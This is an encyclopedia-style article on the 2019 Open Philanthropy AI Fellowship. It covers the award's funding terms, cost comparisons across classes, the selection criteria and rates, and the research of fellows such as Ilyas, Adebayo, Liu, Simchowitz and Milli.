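# The 2019 Open Philanthropy AI Fellows: award terms, selection and rationale

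## What the award was and what it paid

In May 2019 the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy named eight PhD students in machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which systems learn from data, as the second class of its AI Fellowship. The fellowship gave students a stipend, a research budget and their tuition for up to five years. Open Philanthropy's announcement, *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2019), put the cost of the eight awards at about $2,325,000 over five years. Open Philanthropy chose the eight from more than 175 applicants, partly for their interest in the long-term effects of AI, and let them choose what to work on.

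The eight fellows were Aidan Gomez at the University of Oxford; Andrew Ilyas and Julius Adebayo at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT); Lydia T. Liu, Smitha Milli and Max Simchowitz at the University of California, Berkeley; and Pratyusha Kalluri and Siddharth Karamcheti at Stanford.

Open Philanthropy made the award as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI. AI safety is research that aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. AI alignment is the part of AI safety that deals with building systems that robustly try to do what their designers intend. *AI Fellowship*, the programme's main page, adds that this should hold "even when AI systems become much more capable than their designers". Capabilities research aims to make AI systems able to do more, whatever the effect on safety. In practice, safety and capabilities research overlap. Most people would call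 work that makes a model fail less often on unfamiliar inputs safety research, but it also makes the model a better product.

### The funder

Open Philanthropy, which was called the Open Philanthropy Project in 2019, researches causes and advises wealthy donors on where to give. Its main donors are Cari Tuna and her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Their foundation is Good Ventures. The organisation changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. In announcing the change, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had helped the couple give away more than $4 billion. Nearly all the fellowship's documents use the older name.

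In 2019 Open Philanthropy said that it had "recommended" the money for the fellowships, not that it was paying for them itself. Open Philanthropy's *Governance* explains that the organisation typically sends its grant recommendations to a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. A donor-advised fund is an account that a public charity holds and from which donors suggest gifts. Most of the money in this one comes from Tuna and Moskovitz. Some recommendations go to Good Ventures or another body instead. Good Ventures has no full-time staff and relies on research by Open Philanthropy and GiveWell, a charity evaluator, so a recommendation is probably close to a decision.

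Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2019) lists the class among the foundation's grants, with the same month and amount, $2,325,000, so the couple's money very likely paid for the fellows. It is less clear which legal entity sent the cheques.

### What a fellow received

PhD students in computer science seldom fund their own studies. A professor usually employs them as research assistants on a research grant, which covers tuition and a modest salary and ties the student's time to the grant's project. In the United States, more than half of those finishing doctorates in the field report research assistantships or traineeships as their main support. Others are paid to teach. A fellowship is tied to the student rather than to a professor's project, so an adviser needs no grant to take the student on and has less say over what the student studies.

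Each year, the Open Phil fellowship gave each fellow a $40,000 stipend and $10,000 for travel, equipment and other research expenses, and paid their tuition and fees. Support ran from the year of selection to the end of the fifth year of the PhD, and could be renewed after that.

These terms come from notices for later rounds. The earliest is Rutgers GradFund's *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, a listing for graduate students that gives 25 October 2019 as the previous deadline. UCSB GradPost printed the same figures for the round that closed in October 2020. Bergal (2021), in *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, a call for applications on the Women in Machine Learning mailing list, repeated them for the round that closed on 29 October 2021. The programme page also gives these figures. The 2019 class applied earlier, presumably in the autumn of 2018, and no copy of that year's call seems to survive online.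 It is fairly safe to infer that the eight fellows had the same terms, because the figures stayed the same for three rounds in a row.

The total a fellow could receive depended mostly on how far along they were in the PhD. If payments began in autumn 2019, a student just starting a PhD would get five years of support, or 5 × $50,000 = $250,000 in stipend and research money, not counting tuition. A student who had just finished the second year would get three years of support, or $150,000.

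Open Philanthropy said how far along four of the eight fellows were in their studies, which allows a rough check on the total. Karamcheti was about to start, Ilyas was a first-year student, and Kalluri and Milli were in their second year. On the standard terms, these four had five, four, three and three years left, or 15 years of support and $750,000 in stipends and research money. If the other four averaged three more years, the whole class had 27 years of support, and stipends and research money would come to $1,350,000. That would leave $975,000 for tuition and fees, or about $36,000 per fellow per year. The yearly figure would be about $51,000 if the other four averaged two more years, and $25,000 if they averaged four.

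Any of these is plausible for a class split between expensive private universities (MIT and Stanford), a public one (Berkeley) and Oxford. So the published total fits the later terms, but it would also fit a smaller stipend and higher tuition.

According to the programme page, Open Philanthropy attached few conditions to the award. It required no internships, placed no limits on where fellows could intern and made no claim on the intellectual property in their research. Fellows could move their funding to another research group or university, or defer it during an internship. If a fellow wanted to leave academia to do independent research, Open Philanthropy promised to do its best to continue its support. The surviving version of the page mentions the company Anthropic, which did not exist in 2019, so the wording dates from after the 2019 awards and some of these terms may too. Open Philanthropy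 did tell the 2019 fellows that it planned to hold gatherings once or twice a year, where they could meet one another and other researchers with similar interests.

Other funders offered stipends not far below this. Opportunity Desk (2018) advertised the 2019 Facebook Fellowship as covering tuition and fees for up to two years, with a stipend of $37,000 a year, up to $5,000 for conference travel and a visit to the company's headquarters. Siebel School's *Facebook Fellowship*, a university page on the award, lists the same terms. Meta Research's *Announcing the recipients of the 2020 Facebook Fellowship awards* (2020) describes the next year's award as a $42,000 stipend that included conference travel. That equals the earlier $37,000 plus $5,000, which suggests that the travel money had already been annual. If so, a Facebook fellow could get at most $84,000 over two years, besides tuition,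 while an Open Phil fellow with three years of the PhD left could expect $150,000.

The main American government award lasted longer than Facebook's but paid less per year. The National Science Foundation's call for applications due in October 2019, *Graduate Research Fellowship Program (GRFP)*, offered a stipend of $34,000 a year for three years. The agency also paid the university $12,000 a year, and the university had to cover any tuition above that. Each award totaled $138,000. The agency expected to make 1,600 awards a year, only to US citizens, nationals and permanent residents, whereas Open Philanthropy took applicants from any country.

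The Open Phil stipend was higher than either, by $3,000 and $6,000 a year, but the award stood out more for its length. A student who won it at the start of a PhD did not need to look for more funding unless the PhD took more than five years. Fewer students received it, too. Open Philanthropy named eight fellows in 2019, while Facebook named 21, according to Meta Research's *Announcing the 2019 Facebook Fellows and Emerging Scholars* (2019).

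### The cost of the five classes

Open Philanthropy named five classes of fellows between 2018 and 2022. The totals below come from its list of grants to the programme (*Open Phil AI Fellowship*) and its pages for each class. The averages are calculated from these totals.

| Class | Fellows | Estimated total | Average per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | $1,245,000 | about $177,900 |
| 2019 | 8 | $2,325,000 | about $290,600 |
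| 2020 | 10 | $2,300,000 | $230,000 |
| 2021 | 4 | $1,000,000 | $250,000 |
| 2022 | 11 | $1,840,000 | about $167,300 |

Together, the classes had 40 fellows and received $8,710,000, or roughly $218,000 per fellow. The 2019 class had the highest average and the highest total, which was slightly above that of the 2020 class, even though the 2020 class had two more fellows. Open Philanthropy did not publish a reason for this or a breakdown by fellow, so what follows is inference.

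Under the standard terms, the cost of a fellow depends on the number of years left in the PhD and the price of the university. Price probably explains part of the gap between the first two classes. Three of the seven students in Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018) were at European universities (two at Oxford, one at ETH Zurich), where tuition is generally lower than at a private American university. In 2019 only Gomez was outside the United States. But price can't explain all the variation, because the 2021 class cost less per head than the 2019 class even though every student whom Open Philanthropy profiled in 2021 was at Berkeley, Stanford or MIT. The 2019 fellows may have been earlier in their studies, on average, than those of other years. The stipend may also have been lower in 2018 and gone up for the second class; ruling that out would require the early calls for applications.

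The low figure for 2022 is easier to explain. Five of the eleven fellows listed in Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2022) were also funded by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds work on risks from AI, and the two funders split their cost equally. If the $1,840,000 is Open Philanthropy's share alone, and each of the five counts as half a fellow, the average rises to about $216,500. Adam Gleave, one of the other six, was already a fifth-year student, and Open Philanthropy supported students at that stage one year at a time.

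All of these totals are estimates, and they differ from page to page. Open Philanthropy said for each class that it could not know future tuition or exchange rates. For most classes, including the 2020 class, it added that it might update the number as costs became final. Exchange rates mattered because some fellows attended universities that charged in pounds, Swiss francs or Canadian dollars.

For the 2018 class, for example, Open Philanthropy lists a total of $1,245,000, while Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018) lists $1,135,000 for the same seven people. The most likely explanation is that one funder revised its page and the other kept an earlier estimate. Using the lower figure, the 2018 average would be about $162,000 per fellow, the lowest of the five classes.

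The sources disagree on the number of fellows in 2021. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2021) gives a total of $1,000,000 for four researchers but profiles five, while Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2021) lists $1,300,000 for five. Five looks right, given the profiles, and the resulting average of $260,000 would still leave 2019 as the most expensive class per fellow. Both funders report eight fellows and $2,325,000 for 2019. The amount finally spent may differ, because a fellow who left a PhD early, moved to a cheaper university or asked for a sixth year would have changed the total, and neither funder has published what the eight actually drew.

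The table also leaves out some smaller grants to students. In 2018, separately from the fellowship, Open Philanthropy recommended scholarships totaling about $159,000 over two years for two AI researchers. It described the scholarships as part of an effort to grow the field of technical AI safety, a narrower purpose than the one it gave for the fellowship.

### The pause

There has been no class since April 2022. Open Philanthropy says on the programme page that the fellowship will not accept applications "this year" and is "on pause until further notice". The page gives no reason. The notice is undated and was still there in July 2026, when the page carried the funder's new name. Bergal's October 2021 call was for the last round that produced fellows. The three known rounds all closed in October, so the first missed round was probably in autumn 2022.

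## How the fellows were chosen

Open Philanthropy wrote that it chose the 2019 fellows because they reasoned carefully, had technical knowledge and academic excellence, and were interested in building their research around AI's large-scale effects over the long term. It did not publish how it weighed these criteria or who read the applications that year. Nearly all the available detail about the process comes from the last round, which closed in October 2021 and was run by different staff.

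### The application and its readers

In that last round, applicants sent Open Philanthropy a two-page research statement, a CV and up to three letters of recommendation. Referees had an extra week to send the letters. The statement had to explain which topics the applicant cared about, why, and how the work related to global catastrophic risks from advanced AI, which are risks that could permanently worsen humanity's future or cause extinction. Applicants did not have to stick to the plans they described.

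In 2021, full-time PhD students in AI or machine learning could apply at any stage, as could people who expected to start a PhD soon, including final-year undergraduates. Applicants could have other funding. The rules seem to have been much the same in 2019, since that year's fellows included Karamcheti, who had not yet started at Stanford, and Liu, who had already won a Microsoft Ada Lovelace Fellowship.

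Daniel Dewey was the 2019 class's "grant investigator", the staff member responsible for looking into the grant. Dewey was also Open Philanthropy's program officer for potential risks from advanced AI and had planned the fellowship from the start. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a talk from the year before the first class, Dewey (2017) said the organisation hoped to offer a PhD fellowship that autumn. Dewey expected the details to be "sort of experimental and iterative" because Open Philanthropy had never run one.

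Catherine Olsson may have helped Dewey in 2019. Ajeya Cotra, who later led the funder's technical AI safety work, writes in *New roles on my team* (2023) that Olsson had joined the AI team by around that year. Olsson and Dewey were joint investigators for the 2020 class. Both left in 2021, as did Nick Beckstead, who had become their manager. Dewey then worked independently on AI alignment, partly funded by a $175,000 grant listed in Open Philanthropy's *Daniel Dewey AI Alignment Projects 2022*.

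For the autumn 2021 round, Open Philanthropy told applicants that Beckstead, Asya Bergal and a few unnamed outside machine learning researchers would read their statements. It described Beckstead and Bergal as comfortable with the broad outlines of the field but not expert in any particular part of it, so they presumably relied on the outside readers and the letters for finer technical judgments.

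Open Philanthropy also had standing technical advisers. In 2017 Dewey mentioned advisers at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind, and the fellowship's main page later listed advisers at OpenAI, Google Brain (a Google research group) and Stanford. They suggested research topics for that page, and four of them had helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda. It is unclear whether these advisers also read applications. Open Philanthropy probably did ask outside researchers for opinions in 2019, since it had advisers available and the applications must have covered many subfields, but this is unconfirmed.

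If the advisers did help choose the fellows, some may have known the applicants. Two of the 2019 fellows were going to be at Stanford, and Gomez was a student researcher at Google Brain. Open Philanthropy did not explain how it handled such cases. It also did not mention interviews in any of its calls for applications or class announcements.

### What the criteria could measure

Academic excellence was the easiest criterion to check. A CV lists degrees, publications and prizes, and professors can use their letters to compare a student with others they have taught. Liu and Simchowitz, for example, both had a best paper award from the 2018 International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences. But machine learning papers usually have several authors, so a prize does not show how much of the work a given student did. Students at the start of a PhD also have less of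 a record to judge. Karamcheti had an undergraduate degree with some research experience, and had done part of a one-year residency at Facebook's AI lab.

Open Philanthropy did not define technical knowledge or academic excellence, and the two overlap heavily. The research statement gave some separate evidence of technical knowledge. In the 2021 round, Open Philanthropy encouraged applicants to be specific about how they would formulate a problem or what experiments they had in mind, because researchers use words like "interpretability" (roughly, the study of how a model works inside) to mean different things. Someone who can describe a sensible experiment in two pages probably understands the subject. The statement is weaker evidence of how well they would do in a new subject, which mattered because fellows could change topics.

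UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020), a notice for the round that produced the 2021 class, omits careful reasoning from the selection criteria and lists only the other three, though Open Philanthropy's announcement of that class lists all four. The omission probably means little, because Open Philanthropy also left careful reasoning off the list on its main page for the following round but asked for it in the instructions. Applicants in that round could either plan research that Open Philanthropy thought directly valuable or show that they were thinking carefully about how their work bore on catastrophic risk. Open Philanthropy explained that applicants' motivations and reasoning could be more informative than their immediate research plans.

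A two-page statement is an imperfect test of reasoning. Applicants can get help writing it, and Open Philanthropy had set out its own views on AI risk on the same page as the instructions, so an applicant could repeat them. An interviewer could have questioned weak points. It is also unclear how Open Philanthropy would have judged an applicant who had thought hard about catastrophic risk from AI and decided that it was remote. Applicants were asked how their research was relevant to the risk, which assumes that the risk deserves attention.

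Any merit fellowship would look for these qualities, but this one also asked for an interest in AI's long-term, large-scale impacts. Open Philanthropy did not require a record of safety work. When a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, called the fellows early-career AI safety researchers, Catherine Olsson replied that they were "mostly not".

This fits with the view Dewey expressed in 2017 that academic machine learning already had people with the skills for alignment research. Dewey wanted to find PhD students with many of those skills and get them thinking about the problem early. Requiring past safety work would have excluded most of these students.

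Interest in long-term impacts is hard to verify. Students could show in an application that they had read about the subject, had perhaps done a related project and could plausibly explain why it mattered, but not that their interest was sincere or would last through a PhD. They also had a strong incentive to express interest, since several years of funding was at stake and the plans they described were not binding. Letters may have helped if a referee had heard the student talk about long-term impacts before the fellowship came up.

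The 2019 wording was broad, too. A student could honestly have met it without worrying about human extinction. For example, Ruth Fong, a member of the 2018 class, argued in the University of Oxford's news item *DPhil student Ruth Fong selected as AI Fellow* that people need to understand how neural networks behave to understand their failures, such as reflecting human biases. Fong also hoped to reduce AI's risks by encouraging more diversity among the people who build it. Fong may have written something different in the application, but these general concerns about AI's effects on society would fit the criterion as published.

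Later calls were narrower. For the round that closed in October 2020, applicants had to be interested in raising the chance of good outcomes from "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes civilisation as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A year later, Open Philanthropy's main page said applicants should be interested in research that makes a global catastrophe from advanced AI less likely. It is uncertain how much practice changed, because Bergal's email advertising the same round kept the older phrase about long-term, large-scale impacts.

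### Applicants and selection rates

Open Philanthropy published applicant numbers for the first four classes, mostly as "more than" a round figure, so the percentages below are upper limits.

| Class | Applicants | Fellows | Share selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | more than 180 | 7 | 3.9% |
| 2019 | more than 175 | 8 | 4.6% |
| 2020 | more than 380 | 10 | 2.6% |
| 2021 | 397 | 4 (or 5) | 1.0% (or 1.3%) |

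For 2021, Open Philanthropy gives 397 applicants and Good Ventures "more than 397". The 1.3% assumes the likelier class size of five.

The 2019 class had the highest selection rate of the four, and the rate fell sharply afterwards. It could have fallen without any rise in the standard, because a selection rate also depends on who applies. If 8 of 175 applicants meet a fixed standard one year, and 205 more people apply the next year but still only 8 meet it, the rate drops from 4.6% to 2.1%.

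In 2020, Open Philanthropy had roughly twice as many applicants as the year before and named only two more fellows. The extra applicants may have been weaker, since the programme was better known by then and applying was not much work. But if they were as strong as the earlier ones, the standard went up. Telling which happened would require the reviewers' ratings of applicants in both years, and Open Philanthropy has not published any.

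The drop in 2021 has a different cause. The number of fellows fell from ten to five, while the number of applicants barely changed. A stricter standard, a smaller budget, a weaker pool or more people turning down the award could each explain that. Open Philanthropy named the fellows but did not publish how many offers it made.

Class size seems to have been flexible. On its main page, Open Philanthropy guessed that it would fund three to eight applicants a year, but in 2022 it named eleven, some of them jointly funded. It did not say how many people applied for that class.

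### Supervisors and universities

Although the fellowship was open to students in any country, the 2019 fellows came from only four universities. Open Philanthropy named PhD supervisors for five of the fellows.

| Fellow | University | PhD supervisors named |
|---|---|---|
| Aidan Gomez | Oxford | Yarin Gal, Yee Whye Teh |
| Andrew Ilyas | MIT | none |
| Julius Adebayo | MIT | none |
| Lydia T. Liu | Berkeley | Moritz Hardt, Michael I. Jordan |
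| Max Simchowitz | Berkeley | Benjamin Recht, Michael I. Jordan |
| Smitha Milli | Berkeley | Moritz Hardt, Anca Dragan |
| Pratyusha Kalluri | Stanford | Stefano Ermon, Dan Jurafsky |
| Siddharth Karamcheti | Stanford (incoming) | none |

These professors supervised the students' research. Open Philanthropy did not describe any of them as an adviser to the fellowship. There is no sign that they took part in the selection, though a supervisor would normally write one of a student's letters.

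Five of the eight supervisors in the table also had a student in at least one of the 2018, 2020 and 2021 classes. Teh had supervised Chris Maddison, a 2018 fellow. Gal, Hardt and Jurafsky each supervised a 2020 fellow, and Hardt and Jordan shared a student in the 2021 class. Maddison co-supervised Dami Choi, a 2020 fellow at the University of Toronto.

One possible reason for this is that these are strong research groups that attract strong students, so a panel that knew nothing about the professors might have picked the same people. Fellows probably also told others in their groups about the award. A letter from a professor whom the readers know and trust may also count for more. Without a list of all applicants, it is not possible to say how much each of these mattered, but the last would disadvantage good students at less famous universities.

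### The 2018 class

Open Philanthropy's announcement of the 2019 class closely follows the previous year's. Both list the same criteria in the same words and describe the programme's purpose in identical paragraphs. Dewey was the investigator both times, and he reviewed both announcements but wrote neither. The list of criteria is therefore best read as a standing description of the programme, and is poor evidence of what decided the selection in a particular year.

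The seven 2018 fellows came from six universities. Three worked on subjects that Open Philanthropy's main page later listed as promising for AI alignment. Aditi Raghunathan at Stanford wanted to make machine learning systems provably reliable and fair, especially when an adversary is trying to fool them. Felix Berkenkamp at ETH Zurich worked on robots that learn safely in uncertain surroundings, with theoretical guarantees. Fong at Oxford studied the internal representations of neural networks.

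The other four fellows' work was further from AI safety. Maddison, also at Oxford, developed mathematical tools for inference and optimisation, and had been a founding member of the project behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Jon Gauthier at MIT built computational models of how people acquire and understand language, partly to give language systems better objectives. Michael Janner, who was about to start at Berkeley, wanted to build machines that solve problems as flexibly as people do. Noam Brown at Carnegie Mellon University used game theory to build AI that can reason strategically when some information is hidden, and had created Libratus, the first AI to beat top human players at no-limit poker.

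The 2019 class had a similar spread, from Milli, who worked on aligning systems with human values, to Gomez, who worked on making neural networks much larger. Each class included a student who had not yet started a PhD (Janner and Karamcheti) and one who was already working at a Google-owned AI lab (Maddison and Gomez). A year before choosing Gomez, Open Philanthropy had chosen Brown and Maddison, whose research can also look like an odd fit for a funder worried about catastrophic risk.

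## What the eight fellows worked on, then and later

Open Philanthropy's 2019 announcement describes each fellow's research in a short paragraph. Andrew Ilyas and Julius Adebayo aimed to make machine learning systems behave reliably. Lydia T. Liu and Max Simchowitz studied systems whose decisions change the environment they learn from. The other four worked on human preferences, interpretability, language-guided agents and very large neural networks.

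Three papers by fellows from that period became well known. All three came out before the fellowship could have funded them, so they show what kind of researcher Open Philanthropy picked.

### Andrew Ilyas

Ilyas was interested in robust and reliable learning systems and in why modern methods work. In the month of the award, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) offered a new explanation of adversarial examples. These are inputs, usually images, altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) give a wrong answer. Earlier researchers mostly saw them as aberrations caused by the geometry of high-dimensional data or accidents in the training set. Ilyas and colleagues argued that the examples come from real patterns in the data that people can't see.

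In their framework, a feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, such as how furry the animal looks. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it is correlated with the right label, meaning E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0. It is robustly useful if it stays correlated after the worst small change δ an attacker could make to the image, meaning E[min over δ of y·f(x+δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0. Useful features that fail the second test are "non-robust". Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier will use non-robust features too.

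To show that such features exist in real image collections, the team picked a new class for each training image, altered the image very slightly until a standard classifier put it in that class, and gave it the new label. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat", though any person would still see a dog. The team then trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

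| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class picked at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class depends on the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give 10%. In the bottom row, where every dog is labelled "cat" in training, for example, a classifier that learned from visible shapes would call real dogs cats and get almost everything wrong. This one got 43.7% right, so it must have learned something useful from the invisible changes. The middle row is slightly weaker evidence, because a little of the visible signal can leak into the new labels.

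The team also tried removing the non-robust features. They took a classifier trained to resist attacks and rebuilt each training image to keep mainly what that classifier responded to. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images produced a classifier that was accurate and fairly resistant to attack. When they rebuilt the images using a standard classifier instead, the newly trained classifier was accurate but had almost no resistance. Much of the vulnerability therefore comes from the data.

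This would also explain why an image that fools one classifier often fools others, since networks trained separately can pick up the same patterns. But it doesn't cover every case. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples that exploit no useful feature. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a rival explanation, superposition, in which a network stores more features than it can keep separate. The accuracy figures still need explaining, though. The philosophical paper *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) accepts that the features help to predict real data. It suggests that people may miss them because human perception is not sharp enough, or because they are spread across the whole image.

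The paper matters for safety because it implies that an accurate system won't automatically be robust. Developers who want a system to ignore patterns that people can't see have to train it to do so, which sometimes makes it less accurate. Inspecting a finished model is also a problem if it relies on patterns that mean nothing to people, because an explanation in human terms must leave out part of how it works. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that making models both robust and interpretable will require building human assumptions into training.

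Ilyas continued to work on reliability. Stanford's Department of Statistics announced in *A new Stein Fellow for 2024* that Ilyas would join that autumn and work on principles for "predictable, reliable ML". A bibliography, *Andrew Ilyas*, lists 2025 papers on data attribution (tracing a model's behaviour to particular training examples), privacy auditing, choosing training data for robots and the behaviour of language models during the 2024 US election. Wikipedia's *Draft:Andrew Ilyas* describes Ilyas as an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University, but it is a weak source because an editor declined the draft in April 2026.

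### Julius Adebayo

In 2019 Adebayo wanted provable methods for making systems robust and reliable, with a focus on privacy, fairness and changes in conditions after training. Adebayo's best-known paper is instead about how to tell whether an explanation of a model is any good.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, examined a popular kind of explanation for image classifiers. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to the classifier's answer. Researchers had often judged these maps by whether they looked sensible. The paper proposed two tests that do not depend on looks:

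- **Randomise the model.** Replace the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and draw the map again. A map that explains what the network learned should change a lot.
- **Randomise the labels.** Shuffle the labels in the training data and train a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. It has learned nothing real about the link between pictures and labels, so its maps should differ from those of a properly trained network.

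Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps barely changed even when the whole network was random. Integrated gradients and a method that multiplies the gradient by the input fell in between. Their maps still looked much like the originals, and a bird's outline survived several rounds of randomisation, but they no longer matched the originals on which pixels counted for or against the answer.

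This is partly because some methods multiply the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed, by the pixel's own value. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so the product there is always zero and the digit shows up even if the gradients are random. Adebayo and colleagues also found that some maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that uses no trained model.

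An auditor who relied on a method that fails the test could get the same reassuring picture from a working system and a broken one. The paper's example is a system that reads CT scans. If the explanation stays the same after someone assigns the diagnoses at random, it explained nothing about how scans relate to diagnoses. Passing the test isn't enough to make a method reliable, because a map can respond to the network's weights and still mislead. The test was still in use in 2025, when *Disentangling Visual Transformers* used it to check a new image classifier.

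Adebayo did that work during a residency at Google. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), by Adebayo and three co-authors, is the first paper here that acknowledges the fellowship. They introduced known faults into image classifiers and checked whether explanations helped to find them. Explanations that highlight parts of the image did reveal when a model was relying on an irrelevant part, but they did not reliably pick out training examples with wrong labels. In tests with people, they mostly judged a model by its answers and paid little attention to the explanations.

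*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), which also acknowledges the fellowship, examined a harder case. Adebayo, Michael Muelly, Hal Abelson and Been Kim trained classifiers to rely on a false clue, such as a tag, a stripe or a slight blur, in X-rays and pictures of dogs. The three families of explanation they tested all had trouble revealing the clue when the investigator did not already know it, and the blur was hard to detect even for someone looking for it. In a study with 200 participants, people who had not been told about the clue did not clearly reject the faulty models, whichever explanation they saw. Among those who had been told, only users of one method clearly rejected them.

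This matters for safety because the dangerous fault is likely to be one that nobody thought to test for. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputed the conclusion. It proposed a different way to compare explanation methods and argued that some of them may detect unknown false clues. The disagreement is partly about how to measure success, and neither paper shows that an investigator could reliably find such a fault in practice.

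Adebayo took the argument further by trying to build models that need no after-the-fact explanation. According to Adebayo's homepage, Open Philanthropy supported the PhD, and Adebayo then did a postdoc at Prescient Design, a drug-design group. MIT News confirms that Adebayo, who finished the PhD in 2022, co-founded the company Guide Labs. Adebayo, its chief executive, repeats the randomised-weights experiment in *Interpretable Intelligence*, a 2024 essay that the company updated in March 2026, and compares explaining finished models to reading tea leaves.

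The company's main model is Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Before the model produces each piece of text, a layer splits its internal state into about 33,000 concepts that the company labelled, about 100,000 more learned in training, and a remainder. Each possible output's score is the exact sum of the contributions from the concepts and the remainder. A user can see which concepts contributed most and strengthen or weaken them.

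*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a Guide Labs paper with Adebayo as last author, addresses the usual objection to such designs, that they make a model worse. It found that the loss in performance was small and did not grow as computing power increased a thousandfold. The concepts also became easier to interpret. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. It is a small model, so it is not yet known whether the pattern holds for the largest systems.

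A commenter in the forum thread *Steerling-8B* raised the more basic doubt that training a model to match human labels could make it look interpretable without the labelled concepts really driving its output. The exact sum partly resolves this, because a concept with a large contribution does change the score. But the part of the model labelled "coffee" might also carry information unrelated to coffee. Changing a concept and observing the effect is a better test. According to Adebayo, suppressing the relevant concepts cut harmful outputs from 80% to 29%. So the concepts do affect the output, though 29% would be far too high for most uses.

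### Lydia T. Liu and Max Simchowitz

Liu wanted theoretical foundations for algorithms that perform reliably and have a good long-term effect on society. Simchowitz worked on problems that unfold over time, where a learning system chooses what data to collect or its surroundings react to it. They had already co-written a paper combining these interests, which won the best paper award mentioned in their fellowship profiles.

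In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), Liu, Dean and colleagues asked whether common fairness rules help the groups they are meant to protect. Their main example is a bank that lends to people above a certain credit score. Without a fairness rule, the bank picks the cutoff that maximises its profit. "Demographic parity" requires it to lend to the same share of each group, while "equal opportunity" requires the same share only among those in each group who would repay.

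The paper then models how a loan affects the borrower's credit score. In its simulations, repaying raises the score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. If p is the chance of repayment, the expected change is 75p − 150(1 − p), which is positive when p is above two-thirds. If the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, it expects a profit only when p is above 80%. The bank therefore turns down people with a chance between 67% and 80%, even though a loan would raise their scores on average.

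A fairness rule can help by making the bank lend to these people. But if the rule pushes lending further, the bank starts to approve people who are likely to default, and the group's average gain shrinks and eventually becomes a loss. Liu and colleagues proved that either rule can improve a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it, depending on the groups' scores and sizes. Equal opportunity can even lead the bank to lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would with no rule.

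They tested this on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, comparing black and white borrowers. When the bank lost four times as much on a default as it gained on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered black borrowers' average score, while equal opportunity and maximizing profit alone did not. When the bank lost ten times as much, neither fairness rule lowered the average. This more cautious bank rejected more people who would have benefited from a loan, so a fairness rule had more room to help.

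The model is deliberately simple. It covers one round of lending, looks only at a group's average score, and assumes that being refused a loan does no damage. Its main results also assume that the bank knows everyone's true score. If the bank underestimates a disadvantaged group, the fairness rules do harm in fewer situations. These limits make the paper a poor argument against fairness rules in general, but it does show that a rule's effect depends on facts about lending that the rule leaves out.

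The lesson carries over to alignment, although the paper doesn't discuss advanced AI. A system can exactly meet a goal that sounded right to its designer and still leave the people it was supposed to help worse off. Liu and colleagues suggest aiming at the outcome directly, for example by having the bank raise the group's average score as much as it can without giving up more than a fixed amount of profit. That works only if someone can predict the outcome well, which is much harder for a powerful general system than for a loan.

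Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022) built on the idea in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, designing an algorithm that keeps the chance of returning a solution with unfair long-term effects below a limit the user sets. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, treats delayed impact as a case of performative prediction, in which predictions change what they predict. Open Philanthropy did not fund the original paper, which acknowledges a National Science Foundation fellowship.

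Liu later became an assistant professor at Princeton and continued to study the social effects of machine learning, including in education. Simchowitz became an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon and moved towards robotics, working on how robots learn from demonstrations and on the mathematics of control.

### Smitha Milli and Pratyusha Kalluri

Of the eight fellows' research in 2019, Milli's was the closest to AI alignment. Milli wanted to make systems "more value-aligned" and focused on two ways human behaviour makes this hard. People do not always act in their own interest, so a system that copies their choices may learn the wrong goal. They also adapt to systems that judge them, as when applicants learn what a screening program rewards.

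The first problem occurs on a large scale on social media, because platforms often treat a click as a sign that the user wanted to see something. In a study of Twitter that began in 2023, Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues compared the posts the site's ranking algorithm chose with the latest posts from accounts each user followed. The algorithm showed users more angry posts and more hostility towards their political opponents. Users did not prefer the political posts it picked. Milli was later a researcher at Meta.

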